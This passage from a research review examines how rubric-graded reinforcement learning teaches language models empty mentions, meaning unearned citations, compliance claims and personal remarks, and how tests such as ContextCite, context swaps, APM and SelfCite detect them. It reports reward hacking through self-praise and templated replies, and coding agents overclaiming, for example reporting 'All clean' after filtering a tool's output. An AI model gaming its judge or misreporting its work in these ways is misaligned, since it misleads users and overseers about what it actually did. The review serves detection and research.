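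The largest gains were on criteria that are easy to satisfy. "Talk to a doctor first" fits almost any medical reply, and it appeared in the showy summary of the runner's report. Naming a topic is easier than making a particular correct statement about it. The 34.9-point rise shows how quickly training can spread a sentence that earns credit almost regardless of what the user asked, though the added disclaimers may still be good advice.

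The average reply also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three stronger models, using the rubric, preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's reply on 78.4%. In this second comparison, they had to score conciseness and count false claims, which favors shorter replies. But they also rated the trained model 0.85 points lower for factual correctness on a seven-point scale.

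### Judges that overpay

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how often judges credit something that isn't there, which helps check the invented numbers in the worked example. They compared each judge with the majority verdict of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

These percentages include criteria that the replies did meet. If the untrained model met about a quarter of the medical criteria and 30% of the science ones, as the stronger models' scores suggest, then GPT-4o-mini credited missing content roughly 14% of the time on the medical criteria and 28% on the science ones, compared with 6% and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. The worked example's value of 0.1 for *c* is therefore realistic. The 0.6 for a bare claim is harder to check, because the researchers didn't separate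 replies that claimed to include the content from those that left it out.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for mistakes among the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

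In 21.1% of these wrongly credited cases, the judge accepted a reply for being on the right topic without checking for the required statement. In another 17.9%, it inferred a statement that the reply never made. A mention could cause either mistake. For example, "I've kept your training in mind" is on the topic of the runner's training, and a lenient judge may infer from it that the advice suits a marathon runner.

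In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed the same process on questions from outside the training data. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its replies to difficult health questions. Both judges' scores rose at first. Around step 240, the scores from Claude peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while those from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points.

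Strictness alone wouldn't explain why Claude's score fell while the other rose, because a stricter judge would have given lower scores throughout. But Claude's errors could have changed along with the model's style, so Yang and colleagues also examined the replies. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. The researchers point out that many rubrics share generic criteria such as "well-organized", so a template that satisfies one of them earns credit on many prompts at once.

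At step 600, Claude judged that the 8-billion-parameter model met 31.3% of the criteria for context-awareness, its lowest result in any medical category. With the researchers' remedy, which leaves out a random half of the criteria at each training step, it met 44.0%. This might mean that ordinary training had made the model less responsive to context, but the same remedy made almost no difference to a 4-billion-parameter model (34.0% and 34.5%). Claude also judged that fewer than 1% of the criteria asking for citations were met, with or without the remedy, which is too low to show whether training made citations better or worse.

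### A planted reward for self-praise

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which features a judge scores too highly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CHERRL, a testbed in which the researchers choose the judge's weakness. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B grades a reply normally. Another copy checks for a particular feature and adds 0.5 to the reply's score if it finds it.

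The researchers used the testbed to train Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and health questions, with a bonus for one of four features: certain words, a friendly closing, a fixed format or self-praise. Self-praise included claims that the reply had followed the request. The researchers counted reward hacking as starting once the bonus clearly raised scores and the feature had become common among high-scoring replies.

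| Feature that earned the bonus | Start on instruction tasks | Start on health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| Certain words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Friendly closing | Never | Step 68 |
| Fixed format | Step 301 | Never |

Rewarding the model for claiming success was enough to make it do so, though this took several hundred steps. The reward also damaged the model's other abilities. On a separate test of instruction following, the original model scored 31.7, the model trained without any bonus scored 33.3, and the one trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7. On health questions, the same three models scored 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1.

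The researchers think self-praise took so long to spread because it was at first more common in bad answers. During the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise in a successful reply were 0.53 times those in a failed reply on instruction tasks, and 0.57 times on health questions. Rewarding good answers would have discouraged self-praise until the bonus outweighed that effect. The other features had ratios closer to 1 and spread sooner. But this pattern is based on six runs, and self-praise may also have been rare at the start.

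The researchers think the model never exploited the bonus in two cases because the rewarded feature was too rare. Few replies to health questions have the rigid format that would have earned the bonus, so training had little to reinforce. Being able to produce a feature also didn't mean the model would adopt it quickly. Qwen3-4B praised itself 95% of the time when explicitly asked to, but it took more than 450 steps to adopt self-praise as a strategy.

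The bonus makes the cause clear, but it doesn't show that ordinary judges reward self-praise as much as the bonus did. Answers also received the bonus whether or not they were good, whereas in the worked example a claim earns extra credit only when the attempt fails. Wang, Hao and colleagues list earlier rubric-trained systems whose developers reported self-praise and a flattering tone, so the choice of feature wasn't arbitrary.

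### Copied from text or taught by reward?

A simpler explanation for empty mentions is that models pick them up by imitating text. People often write "as requested" and "I've kept this short", and a model trained on such text may copy the phrases without learning when they are true. On this account, the habit exists before reinforcement learning, which fails to remove it.

Some results fit this well. Both before and after training, a small model in Yoon and colleagues' experiment announced that every sentence ended with an emoji. The program checked for emoji, so the announcement was presumably not rewarded. Khan and Bhuyan's search agents likewise changed little in how they cited sources after training with rewards that didn't depend on citations.

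Imitation alone can't explain the compliance claims, though. In experiments by Wang, Shi and colleagues, these claims became more common during reinforcement learning. In *AdvancedIF*, they appeared during training and disappeared when the researchers added a criterion against self-evaluation. In CHERRL, rewarding self-praise made it more common. All three results would be expected if the reward was driving the change.

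The two explanations are compatible if imitation supplies the first examples and the reward determines how common they become. A phrase that doesn't affect the reward stays about as common as it was. If a judge gives credit for the phrase, it becomes more common, and does so faster if the model was already using it. The teacher's examples may have mattered so much because they gave reinforcement learning plenty of claims to reinforce.

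It is less clear where remarks about the user's life come from. Most of the evidence comes from finished models, so it can't show whether phrases like "since you're a vegetarian" became more common during reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues attribute many unwanted personal details to a model's tendency to repeat words in its context, which wouldn't require any reward for mentioning them. But Zhang and colleagues found that several open models rated replies with explicit mentions higher, so training with one of those models as the judge could well make such mentions more common.

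Researchers could separate the two influences with four versions of the same model. They would fine-tune two on examples without compliance claims and two on examples in which 5% of the replies contain one. They would then train one model from each pair with a judge that credits the claims and the other with a judge that ignores them.

| | Judge ignores claims | Judge credits claims |
|---|---|---|
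| No claims in the examples | Claims should stay rare | Claims spread only if the reward can build on very rare phrases |
| Claims in 5% of the examples | Claims should stay near 5% | Claims stay near 5% if imitation explains them, and spread if the reward does |

The first pair's earlier training on ordinary text would still have included such phrases, so this experiment can't test how a model never trained on them would behave. It would show the effect of the fine-tuning examples, which developers can control.

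### One habit or several?

An assistant might cite pages it didn't use, claim to have followed instructions it ignored, and mention a marathon that didn't affect its answer. These behaviors could come from one general habit of trying to look attentive, or from three separate habits that look alike. Training a model to stop falsely claiming that it followed instructions would improve its citations only if the two behaviors are connected.

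The best argument for a single habit is that the same kind of grading could produce all three behaviors. In each case, the judge sees a sign of attention and can't easily check whether the attention is real. Models also sometimes carry what they learn in one setting into another. Wang, Shi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on documents about reward hacking affected how models later behaved. Similarly, a model that is rewarded for saying it complied might learn to mention sources and personal facts in the same way.

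However, the mechanisms researchers have found so far look fairly different. Van Dort and Heuss traced citations in one Llama model largely to names that appear in both the question and the document. Matching names couldn't produce "all instructions are followed", which contains no names. Judges also score the kinds of mention differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked down explicit personal mentions, while Qwen3-32B gave full marks for a bare claim of compliance. A developer's choice of judge could therefore encourage one kind of mention and discourage another.

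The 0.90 correlation across five models doesn't settle the question because it covers only mentions of personal facts, not citations or instructions. CHERRL came closer to a useful test because it trained separate models to favor different features. An easy first step would be to check whether the model trained to favor self-praise also used more friendly closings, although neither feature involves sources or stored facts.

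A proper transfer experiment would start with one open model and three sets of tasks: requests with instructions about procedure, questions with supplied documents, and requests for advice with a stored user profile. Researchers would train a separate copy on each set, giving the first a bonus for claiming to have followed the instructions, the second for adding citations, and the third for mentioning the profile, whether or not the content depended on what it mentioned. A control copy would train on the same mix of tasks but get its bonus for a neutral phrase such as "Here is my answer", to show whether rewarding any stock phrase makes a model more likely to use others.

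The researchers would then test every copy on all three sets without any bonus. They would count empty mentions by rerunning each request with the relevant piece of context removed or changed, or by checking the log when an instruction concerns procedure. Let *E*ⱼ(*i*) be the percentage of replies to tasks of type *j* that contain an empty mention after training on type *i*, and *E*ⱼ(0) the same percentage for the control. The amount of transfer is

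*T* = (*E*ⱼ(*i*) − *E*ⱼ(0)) / (*E*ⱼ(*j*) − *E*ⱼ(0))

The denominator is the effect of training directly on type *j*. Suppose the control adds empty citations to 10% of its replies, the copy trained on citations to 60%, and the copy trained on compliance claims to 30%. Then *T* = 20/50 = 0.4, so training on compliance claims increased empty citations 40% as much as training on citations did. Values near 1 in every direction would point to a single habit, and values near 0 to separate ones. Transfer might also run in only one direction, for example from compliance claims to citations.

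Each copy should reach a similar rate of empty mentions on its own tasks before the comparison. Otherwise a copy could show little transfer just because it hadn't learned its own habit yet, and the CHERRL results suggest that some signs take several times as long to learn as others. The researchers would also need several runs of each kind. When Yang and colleagues ran two of their training conditions twice on a 4-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's average score differed by 3.1 points between runs of one condition and by 0.8 points between runs of the other.

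The researchers could then use the same copies to test whether the habits also disappear together. They could penalize empty compliance claims in a model that had learned all three habits. If its empty citations and personal remarks also became rarer, developers could treat all three habits as one problem. If only the compliance claims declined, each kind of mention would need its own training.

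## Tests that separate use from mention

The transfer experiment depends on counting empty mentions, so it needs tests that an assistant can't pass just by referring to its context. Researchers can remove or replace a piece of context, delete the mentions from the reply before grading it, or compare the reply with a log of what the assistant did.

### Removing a piece of context

To test whether an assistant used the runner's report, a researcher could generate 100 summaries with the report and 100 without it, delete the page numbers from both sets, and count how many in each include the tablet trial. The difference gives *D*, the measure of dependence defined earlier. A third set generated with the report shows how much the summaries vary by chance. If the context contains several documents, removing an irrelevant one of similar length shows whether shortening the prompt alone changes the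 summary.

*Beyond Preference Following* (2026), which tests models on rewriting text to suit a user, builds such comparisons into every case. The model receives the same request with four versions of the user's profile: an empty one, the relevant preference alone, that preference with other writing preferences, and all of these with irrelevant personal facts. Comparing the first two shows what the preference changes, and comparing the last two shows whether irrelevant facts interfere with it.

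If *D* is clearly larger than in the controls, the assistant used the piece. If it isn't, the assistant may have ignored the piece, but it may also have known the fact already or found it elsewhere in the context.

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a second copy of a fact makes the test misleading. In 30 of 154 questions about long PDFs, a required fact also appeared outside the location the benchmark had marked as its source. One question asked for the highest share of voters who had seen more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92%, appeared in both a chart and the text on page 7, and twice on page 34.

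The researchers gave four models six pages at a time, always including a copy. They covered either the marked location or every copy they had found. The table includes only questions that the model answered correctly with nothing covered.

| Model | Correct with the marked location covered | Correct with every known copy covered | Correct in the first case but not the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% |
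| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |

For the answers in the last column, covering one location would wrongly suggest that the model didn't need the fact from the document. Covering random lines of the same area changed only 4% to 10% of results, so the loss of text alone doesn't explain the effect. Each model had 25 to 32 such questions, all with a copy by design, so these percentages don't apply to documents in general. Some answers also stayed the same because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo.

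Covering every copy still can't show which one the model read, so a citation to page 7 could be unfaithful.

### ContextCite: many passages at once

Testing every sentence of a 30-page report separately would take hundreds of reruns, and testing groups of sentences would take far more. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the effect of every sentence from a few dozen runs:

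1. Choose a statement in the model's reply.
2. Delete a random selection of sentences from the context, each with a probability of one half.
3. Calculate the probability *p* that the model would write the same statement from what is left. The model doesn't have to write a new reply.
4. Repeat this with other random selections, 32 in all.
5. Fit a formula that predicts *p* from which sentences were present:

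log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + Σ *wᵢvᵢ*

Here *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if it was deleted. The weight *wᵢ* is the sentence's score, and *b* is a constant. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets most of them to zero.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. So few runs are enough because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences the statement depends on, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

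When asked which artist had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, Llama-3-70B answered Steven Wilson. A passage about his 2011 album scored highest (7.96), followed by one that lists King Crimson among the bands he had worked with (5.17). A runner could use such scores to check whether the pages cited in her summary are the ones that affected it.

To check the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's probability fell. ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives they tried. One alternative, adding up the model's attention to each sentence, worked nearly as well for one model but poorly for another.

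ContextCite takes about 32 times as much compute as writing the reply, although the runs can happen in parallel. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates removing one source at a time with less compute, for instance by running the test on a smaller model, but the smaller model's scores match the original model's less closely. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes AT2, which learns once how a model's attention predicts the effect of deletions and can then score new replies with little compute.

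Like any removal test, ContextCite can underestimate a passage's influence when other passages state the same fact. When Yuan and colleagues ran it on documents that stated a fact more than once, the marked passage received about a third of its usual score. The scores of all the copies added up to about what a single passage normally receives, so summing the scores of passages that state the same fact should help.

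Deleting part of the context can also miss indirect use. Suppose a reply reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the birth year from the context hardly affects the second sentence, because the model can work out the age from the first.

Testing for use is harder when the model could have answered from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested whether ContextCite's scores could be used to tell if an answer came from memory or followed the passages. On Qwen2.5-7B, a detector based on the scores ranked a random answer from memory above a random answer that followed the passages with probability 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. A passage can make an answer more likely even if the model would have given that answer without it.

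The best methods tested compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and scored an average of 0.79 across six models. These methods mostly detect whether the model already knew the number. Among answers that Qwen2.5-7B could give unaided, they scored only 0.651. At best, 45% of the answers that the researchers' own detector flagged came from memory, so most of its warnings would have been false alarms.

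### Swapping in a different fact or profile

As the Berlin and Bonn example showed, swapping a fact in the context can reveal use that removing it does not. If the answer stays the same, that suggests the assistant relied on memory, provided the new fact is plausible. The researcher has to change every copy of the fact and count unclear cases separately. Abbas and colleagues discarded 19% to 24% of their cases as undecided.

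A researcher can also swap a user's whole profile for someone else's and measure how much worse the replies become. In *PRIME* (2025), every performance measure fell, even when the replacement came from the most similar user. But PRIME stores some of its information about each user in separately trained model weights, and the researchers swapped those too, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the profile text.

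In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) asked how much of such a drop has to do with the user. Their model sorted news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user's history, which the system had compressed into a few vectors.

| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and content | 78.4% |
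| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, with a model trained without histories | 77.1% |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered the score by 10.1 points. This drop alone isn't strong evidence of personalization, because a random user also reads about different topics. When the researchers supplied only the categories of the earlier articles, the gap between the right and the random user was still 86% as large. When they used other people's articles on matching topics instead, the gap shrank to 0.9 points.

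A random history was also worse than none, so much of the 10.1 points comes from the harm done by a misleading history. A model given the user's own history did only 2.3 points better than one that had learned to work without a history. For users whose data the model hadn't seen in training, the advantage of their own history over a similar user's was 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2.

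The model used the histories, since changing them changed its answers, but it may have used little beyond their topics. A researcher who wants to know whether an assistant uses the runner's marathon training should change only that fact, because swapping in a stranger's profile would also change her diet. *Less Is Personal* (2026) does something similar with longer histories, replacing one record at a time with another user's record on comparable content.

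### Deleting the mentions before grading

A researcher can delete the phrases that refer to the user and have graders score the reply again. If the score drops, the graders were giving credit for those phrases. If it stays the same, they were probably responding to the rest of the reply. Any cut may make a reply read less smoothly, so the researcher can also delete equally long phrases that don't refer to the user, as a control.

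Telling the graders to ignore the mentions is easier but less reliable. In *GradeTrap* (2026), labels in an image, such as a teacher's review or an official answer key, shifted models' judgments even when the models were explicitly told to ignore them. A grader's explanation may not reveal the problem, since Marioriyad and colleagues found that graders rarely acknowledged some of the labels that had changed their verdicts.

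Deleting a mention should leave the advice intact. "Since you're a vegetarian, try chickpea curry" can become "Try chickpea curry". In a training plan "for your marathon in October", the length of the plan is part of the advice and should stay, even though it reveals which profile the assistant had.

An unchanged score isn't enough to determine whether the assistant used the profile, because graders may like generic advice. A better test combines deletion with a profile swap. Suppose an assistant answers 200 requests, such as what to cook or which headphones to buy. For each one, a coin toss decides whether it receives the runner's profile or that of a chess player who eats meat. The assistant mentions a profile detail in 160 replies (80%). A researcher deletes the mentions, and graders who don't know the result of the toss pick the profile that better fits each reply. They are right 112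 times (56%).

Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 points. The result is 1.7 standard errors above chance. Guessing would land at least this far from 50% about one time in ten, so the graders' result isn't distinguishable from chance by the usual standard of one in twenty.

If the mentions had been left in, the graders would probably have been right about 90% of the time, by recognizing the profile in 160 replies and guessing correctly on half of the other 40. Most of the visible personalization was therefore in the mentions.

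This doesn't prove that the assistant never used the profiles. The 95% interval for the graders' accuracy runs from 49% to 63%. If the graders always recognize a reply that used a profile and guess on the rest, then

accuracy = *u* + (1 − *u*)/2

where *u* is the share of replies that used it. An accuracy of 56% corresponds to *u* = 12%, and 63% to *u* = 26%. So the assistant may have used the profile in up to about a quarter of its replies. Even then, at least 54% of the replies would have mentioned a profile without using it.

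The calculation assumes that graders can recognize use. To check this, the researcher could give them replies from an assistant clearly instructed to adapt its advice to the profile without mentioning it. If the graders did no better on those, the researcher could learn little about the assistant from the original 56%. The test is also fairly small, since it would take about 540 replies to have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 56%.

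The coin toss makes 50% the right baseline, because neither the request nor the general quality of the reply reveals the profile. Other tests need a different baseline. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models picked the reply that suited a particular user 70% to 75% of the time without seeing the user's profile, partly because that user's wishes overlapped with what most people want. A score of 75% with the profile would therefore be weak evidence that a reward model had used it.

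A swap can also test the grader. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator who knew nothing about the user preferred the unpersonalized reply in 62.5% of comparisons. When the evaluator saw the user's profile, this fell to 54.8%. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that drop, so most of the drop came from the match between profile and user. The rest may have come from having any profile to read.

### Pretending to know the user

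Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, tested how easily a judge mistakes a familiar tone for personalization. They had Qwen3.5-27B answer each of 100 ordinary requests three times, once with no special instruction, once with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well, and once with an instruction to be warm. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, also answered the requests. Neither model received any information about a user.

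The model gpt-oss-120b then scored the replies on a scale that the researchers describe as 1 to 10. It judged personalization three times, once without a profile, once with a random list of traits, and once with a detailed invented persona.

| Reply | Quality | Personalization, no profile | Personalization, list of traits | Personalization, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, no instruction | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
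| Qwen3.5-27B, "knows the user" | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no instruction | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

The personalization score rose from 1.90 to 8.89 when the assistant pretended to know the user. Spohn and colleagues report a 369% increase, which fits these figures after rounding. The judge gave the same replies a lower score for quality, so it wasn't just rewarding better writing.

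This is the most striking comparison, but also the one in which the judge had nothing to check the replies against. A score of 8.89 may be a fair answer to the question of how personal a reply *sounds*. With a persona to compare, the judge gave the pretence only 1.78, still near the bottom of the scale. (Some averages in that column are below 1, so the judge must sometimes have given scores outside the stated range.)

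Even so, a model could more than double that score by sounding familiar, without learning anything about the user.

### A test that generic replies can't win

The Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM) benchmark makes a judge's general preferences cancel out. Each simulated user has traits, such as enthusiasm, that show in how they write. A random table, hidden from the assistant, determines which style of reply goes with each trait. Enthusiastic users may want persuasive replies in one run and replies that avoid persuasion in the next.

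Let *aᵢ* be 1 if the user has trait *i*, −1 if they have its opposite, and 0 if the trait doesn't apply. Let *Cⱼᵢ* be the entry in the random table that links trait *i* to style *j*, and *Jⱼ*(*y*) the judge's score for how strongly reply *y* shows that style. The user's preference for style *j* is Σᵢ *Cⱼᵢaᵢ*, and the reward is the sum of the style scores weighted by these preferences.

Now take a reply *y*₀ from a model that doesn't personalize. The proof that its expected reward is zero has four steps:

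1. Written out in full, the reward is *r* = Σⱼ Σᵢ *Cⱼᵢ aᵢ Jⱼ*(*y*₀).
2. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so E[*r*] = Σⱼ Σᵢ E[*Cⱼᵢ aᵢ Jⱼ*(*y*₀)].
3. The table is independent of the user, the request and the reply, so each term splits into E[*Cⱼᵢ*] × E[*aᵢ Jⱼ*(*y*₀)].
4. Each entry in the table averages zero, so every term is zero, and E[*r*] = 0.

Suppose there is one trait, enthusiasm, and one style, persuasiveness, and a coin toss sets the link between them to +1 or −1. If the judge gives every generic reply to an enthusiastic user 8 for persuasiveness, the reward is 8 half the time and −8 the other half, for an average of zero. The average would also be zero if the judge gave every reply 10. A system that has learned the link might score 8 when the user wants persuasion and 3 when they don't, for an average reward of (8 − 3)/2 = 2.5.

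The proof assumes that the entries average zero, that the table is independent of everything else, including random variation in the judge's scores, and that the reward is a weighted sum. A generic reply's score of zero is an average over many possible tables, so the reply can do well or badly with any one of them. Spohn and colleagues averaged their results over ten tables.

The theorem is stated for models that ignore the user's history, but the proof requires only that the reply be independent of the table. A model could read the history and match the user's enthusiasm, and its expected reward would still be zero. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that a model ignored the user. To do better, a model has to learn something about the table from feedback during training, so the proof doesn't cover a model that ignores the history but has trained on feedback from the same table.

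A second theorem concerns comparisons between two non-personalizing replies. If every set of user preferences is as likely as its reverse, each reply wins half the time, counting ties as half a win.

The main experiment used ten traits, ten styles, 4,000 training users and 1,000 test users. The next table shows the win-to-loss ratio against a non-personalized reply, excluding ties, for users with one active trait.

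| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Examples of what similar users liked | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Summaries of what similar users liked | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| A learned prompt based on the user's history | 1.00 | Not reported |
| A classifier that predicts the user's preferred style | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| The user's true preferred style | 1.64 | 2.88 |

The non-personalized model's ratio is close to 1, as the theorem predicts. The classifier's ratio of 1.79 means it won about 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Its ratio rose from 1.52 with one earlier conversation to 2.21 with four, which is good evidence that it used the history. Even with the true preference, Qwen lost about a quarter of these comparisons, partly because a short factual answer leaves little room for style.

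The classifier also had a cost. Following its style instructions lowered Qwen's accuracy on a test of age bias by 14.1 points, from 92.9%.

APM avoids rewarding empty mentions, but it covers only style, and its users are artificial. It can't show whether an assistant used the runner's diet, because the link between being vegetarian and wanting meatless recipes isn't arbitrary. Removal and swap tests are more suitable for facts like that.

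### Checking the reply against a log

When an assistant describes its own actions, a researcher can split the description into claims and check each one against the log. The results are the shares of claims that the log supports, contradicts and can't settle. The log has to be complete, and if a judge model does the matching, people should check a sample of its decisions.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on these runs were misleading, because they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Runs with overclaiming also missed more of the defects researchers had planted than runs in which the agent opened every file. Some of this difference is expected, because an agent that skips a file would miss its defects even if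 it admitted skipping it.

A report can leave out actions without being misleading. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) covers 5,115 sessions, with a median of 59 actions per session and four claims per final report. On average, the reports referred to only 9.4% of the actions, but a report that listed everything would be as long as the log. About a third of the claims concerned outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed", which are hard to confirm from a list of actions.

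An agent can also perform an action but overstate the result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a tool to check code for errors. The agent filtered the output down to a line stating that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, then reported "All clean." That line showed that the check had finished, but not whether it had found errors.

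A contradiction between the log and the reply is strong evidence of a false claim, but a match shows only that the action took place. An assistant that opened page 19 of the runner's report could still have written her summary from general knowledge. The researcher would need to remove or change that page to find out whether the assistant used it.

### Unnatural edits and facts to ignore

Removing or changing text can create new problems in the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. If the model's answer about San Francisco then changes, the changed reference may be the reason.

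Altered facts can confuse people as well as models. Abbas and colleagues asked three annotators whether answers had followed the altered passages or come from memory. The majority disagreed with the automatic labels on 20 of 116 answers. In 18 of these, the annotators said the answer came from memory even though it gave the altered number, and they often objected that the number looked wrong. Researchers can try several small edits to check that the result doesn't depend on any one of them.

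None of these tests shows whether a reply *should* depend on a fact. To detect personalization that narrows the user's choices too much, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the range of options in a personalized reply with the range in a generic one.

Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which facts should matter. In one task from Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, a user has moved to another city without telling the assistant and asks for something to do locally. The history contains signs of both cities. Removing the signs of the new city should change the recommendation, but removing those of the old one should not.

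## Rewards that pay for use instead of mention

One way to audit a finished model is to remove a page from the runner's report and rerun the request. Developers can also run tests like this during training and give the model a higher reward for citing a page that affected its answer than for citing one that merely agrees with it. This is the most direct remedy for empty mentions, but remedies that take fewer resources work in some cases.

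### From banned phrases to measured dependence

| Remedy | What it discourages | What can still earn credit |
|---|---|---|
| Ban certain phrases | The listed wording | The same claim in other words |
| Tell the judge to ignore claims and quote its evidence | Bare claims of success | General knowledge that fits the criterion |
| Add a criterion against self-description | "All instructions are followed" | Failing to follow them without saying so |
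| Check with a program or a log | False claims about length, format or actions | Opening a page and not using it |
| Reward dependence | Citing sources that made no difference | Dependence that doesn't help the user |

Banning phrases is the weakest option because it targets only wording. A filter that catches "since you're a vegetarian" will miss "for a plant-based athlete like you". It also penalizes an assistant that used the user's diet to choose a recipe as much as one that only mentioned it.

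Better instructions for the judge help more. When Wang, Shi and colleagues had the judge ignore claims and quote its evidence, their fine-tuned model's score fell by roughly half. In *AdvancedIF*, a criterion against self-evaluation removed the compliance claims. But quoting a sentence about iron from the showy summary doesn't show whether the model took it from the report.

Persuasive wording can't sway a reward computed by a program, but the program may still count mentions instead of use. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) describes the usual citation reward for systems that answer from documents as the share of required citation markers that appear in the reply. A reply that cited every document would get full marks on this part. The model may also stop learning from such simple checks. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained a model to write research reports, the reward for correct format reached its maximum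 early. Switching off the citation reward halfway through training left the average score about the same (61.2, compared with 60.6 with the reward on). Those scores are for whole reports, so the citations may still have changed.

### How SelfCite's reward works

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a citation according to what happens when the cited text is missing. The model receives a context *C* of numbered sentences. It writes a statement *r*, then the numbers of the sentences it cites, *E*.

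If the citation is *necessary*, the model should be less likely to write the statement without the cited sentences:

drop = log p(*r* | *C*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*)

If it is *sufficient*, the cited sentences alone should keep the statement about as likely as the whole context did:

hold = log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C*)

When we add the two, log p(*r* | *C*) cancels, which leaves

reward = log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*)

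The model only calculates the probability of a statement it has already written, with the question and the earlier part of the reply still in place. The citation marker isn't part of *r*, so adding a marker alone can't raise the reward.

Suppose the runner's assistant has written that taking iron tablets every second day works as well as taking them daily, and that iron helps the blood carry oxygen. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

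| Citation | p with the whole report | p with the cited page only | p without the cited page | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet result, p. 19, which the model relied on | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 4.61 | 0.22 | 4.83 |
| Oxygen, p. 4, attached afterwards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Tablet result, p. 11, the wrong page | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.20 | 0 | −4.20 | −4.20 |

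Page 4 supports the sentence about oxygen, so a checker would accept the citation. But the model would have written almost the same thing without that page, so the reward is close to zero.

The reward still doesn't train the model to leave that citation out. If the model cites nothing, *E* is empty, and the reward becomes log p(*r* | no context) − log p(*r* | *C*). The oxygen sentence has a probability of 0.17 without any context, which makes this reward −0.16, so the unneeded citation scores slightly higher. A developer who wanted the model to omit it would have to set a minimum score. Chuang and colleagues set one of 1.5 when they turned ContextCite's scores into citations for comparison, but their own reward has none.

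The method also keeps the statement fixed and compares only the citations, so it can teach a model to cite the pages it used, but not to use the pages when writing the statement. The showy summary would have better page numbers but still recommend red meat.

### What the training achieved

Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to cite individual sentences. The model produced ten candidate citations for each statement, and Chuang's team kept the one with the highest reward. They then used 2,000 questions about documents to train the model to prefer replies with the improved citations over the same replies with the original ones.

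They tested the citations on LongBench-Cite, a set of long-document tasks. GPT-4o judged whether each statement was fully supported and whether each citation was relevant, and the F1 score combines both judgments.

| System | Average citation F1 |
|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| Choosing the best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| After preference training | 77.9 |
| Preference training, then the best of ten | 79.1 |
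| ContextCite, 32 runs | 64.3 |
| ContextCite, 256 runs | 68.9 |
| Anthropic's citation tool with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.3 |

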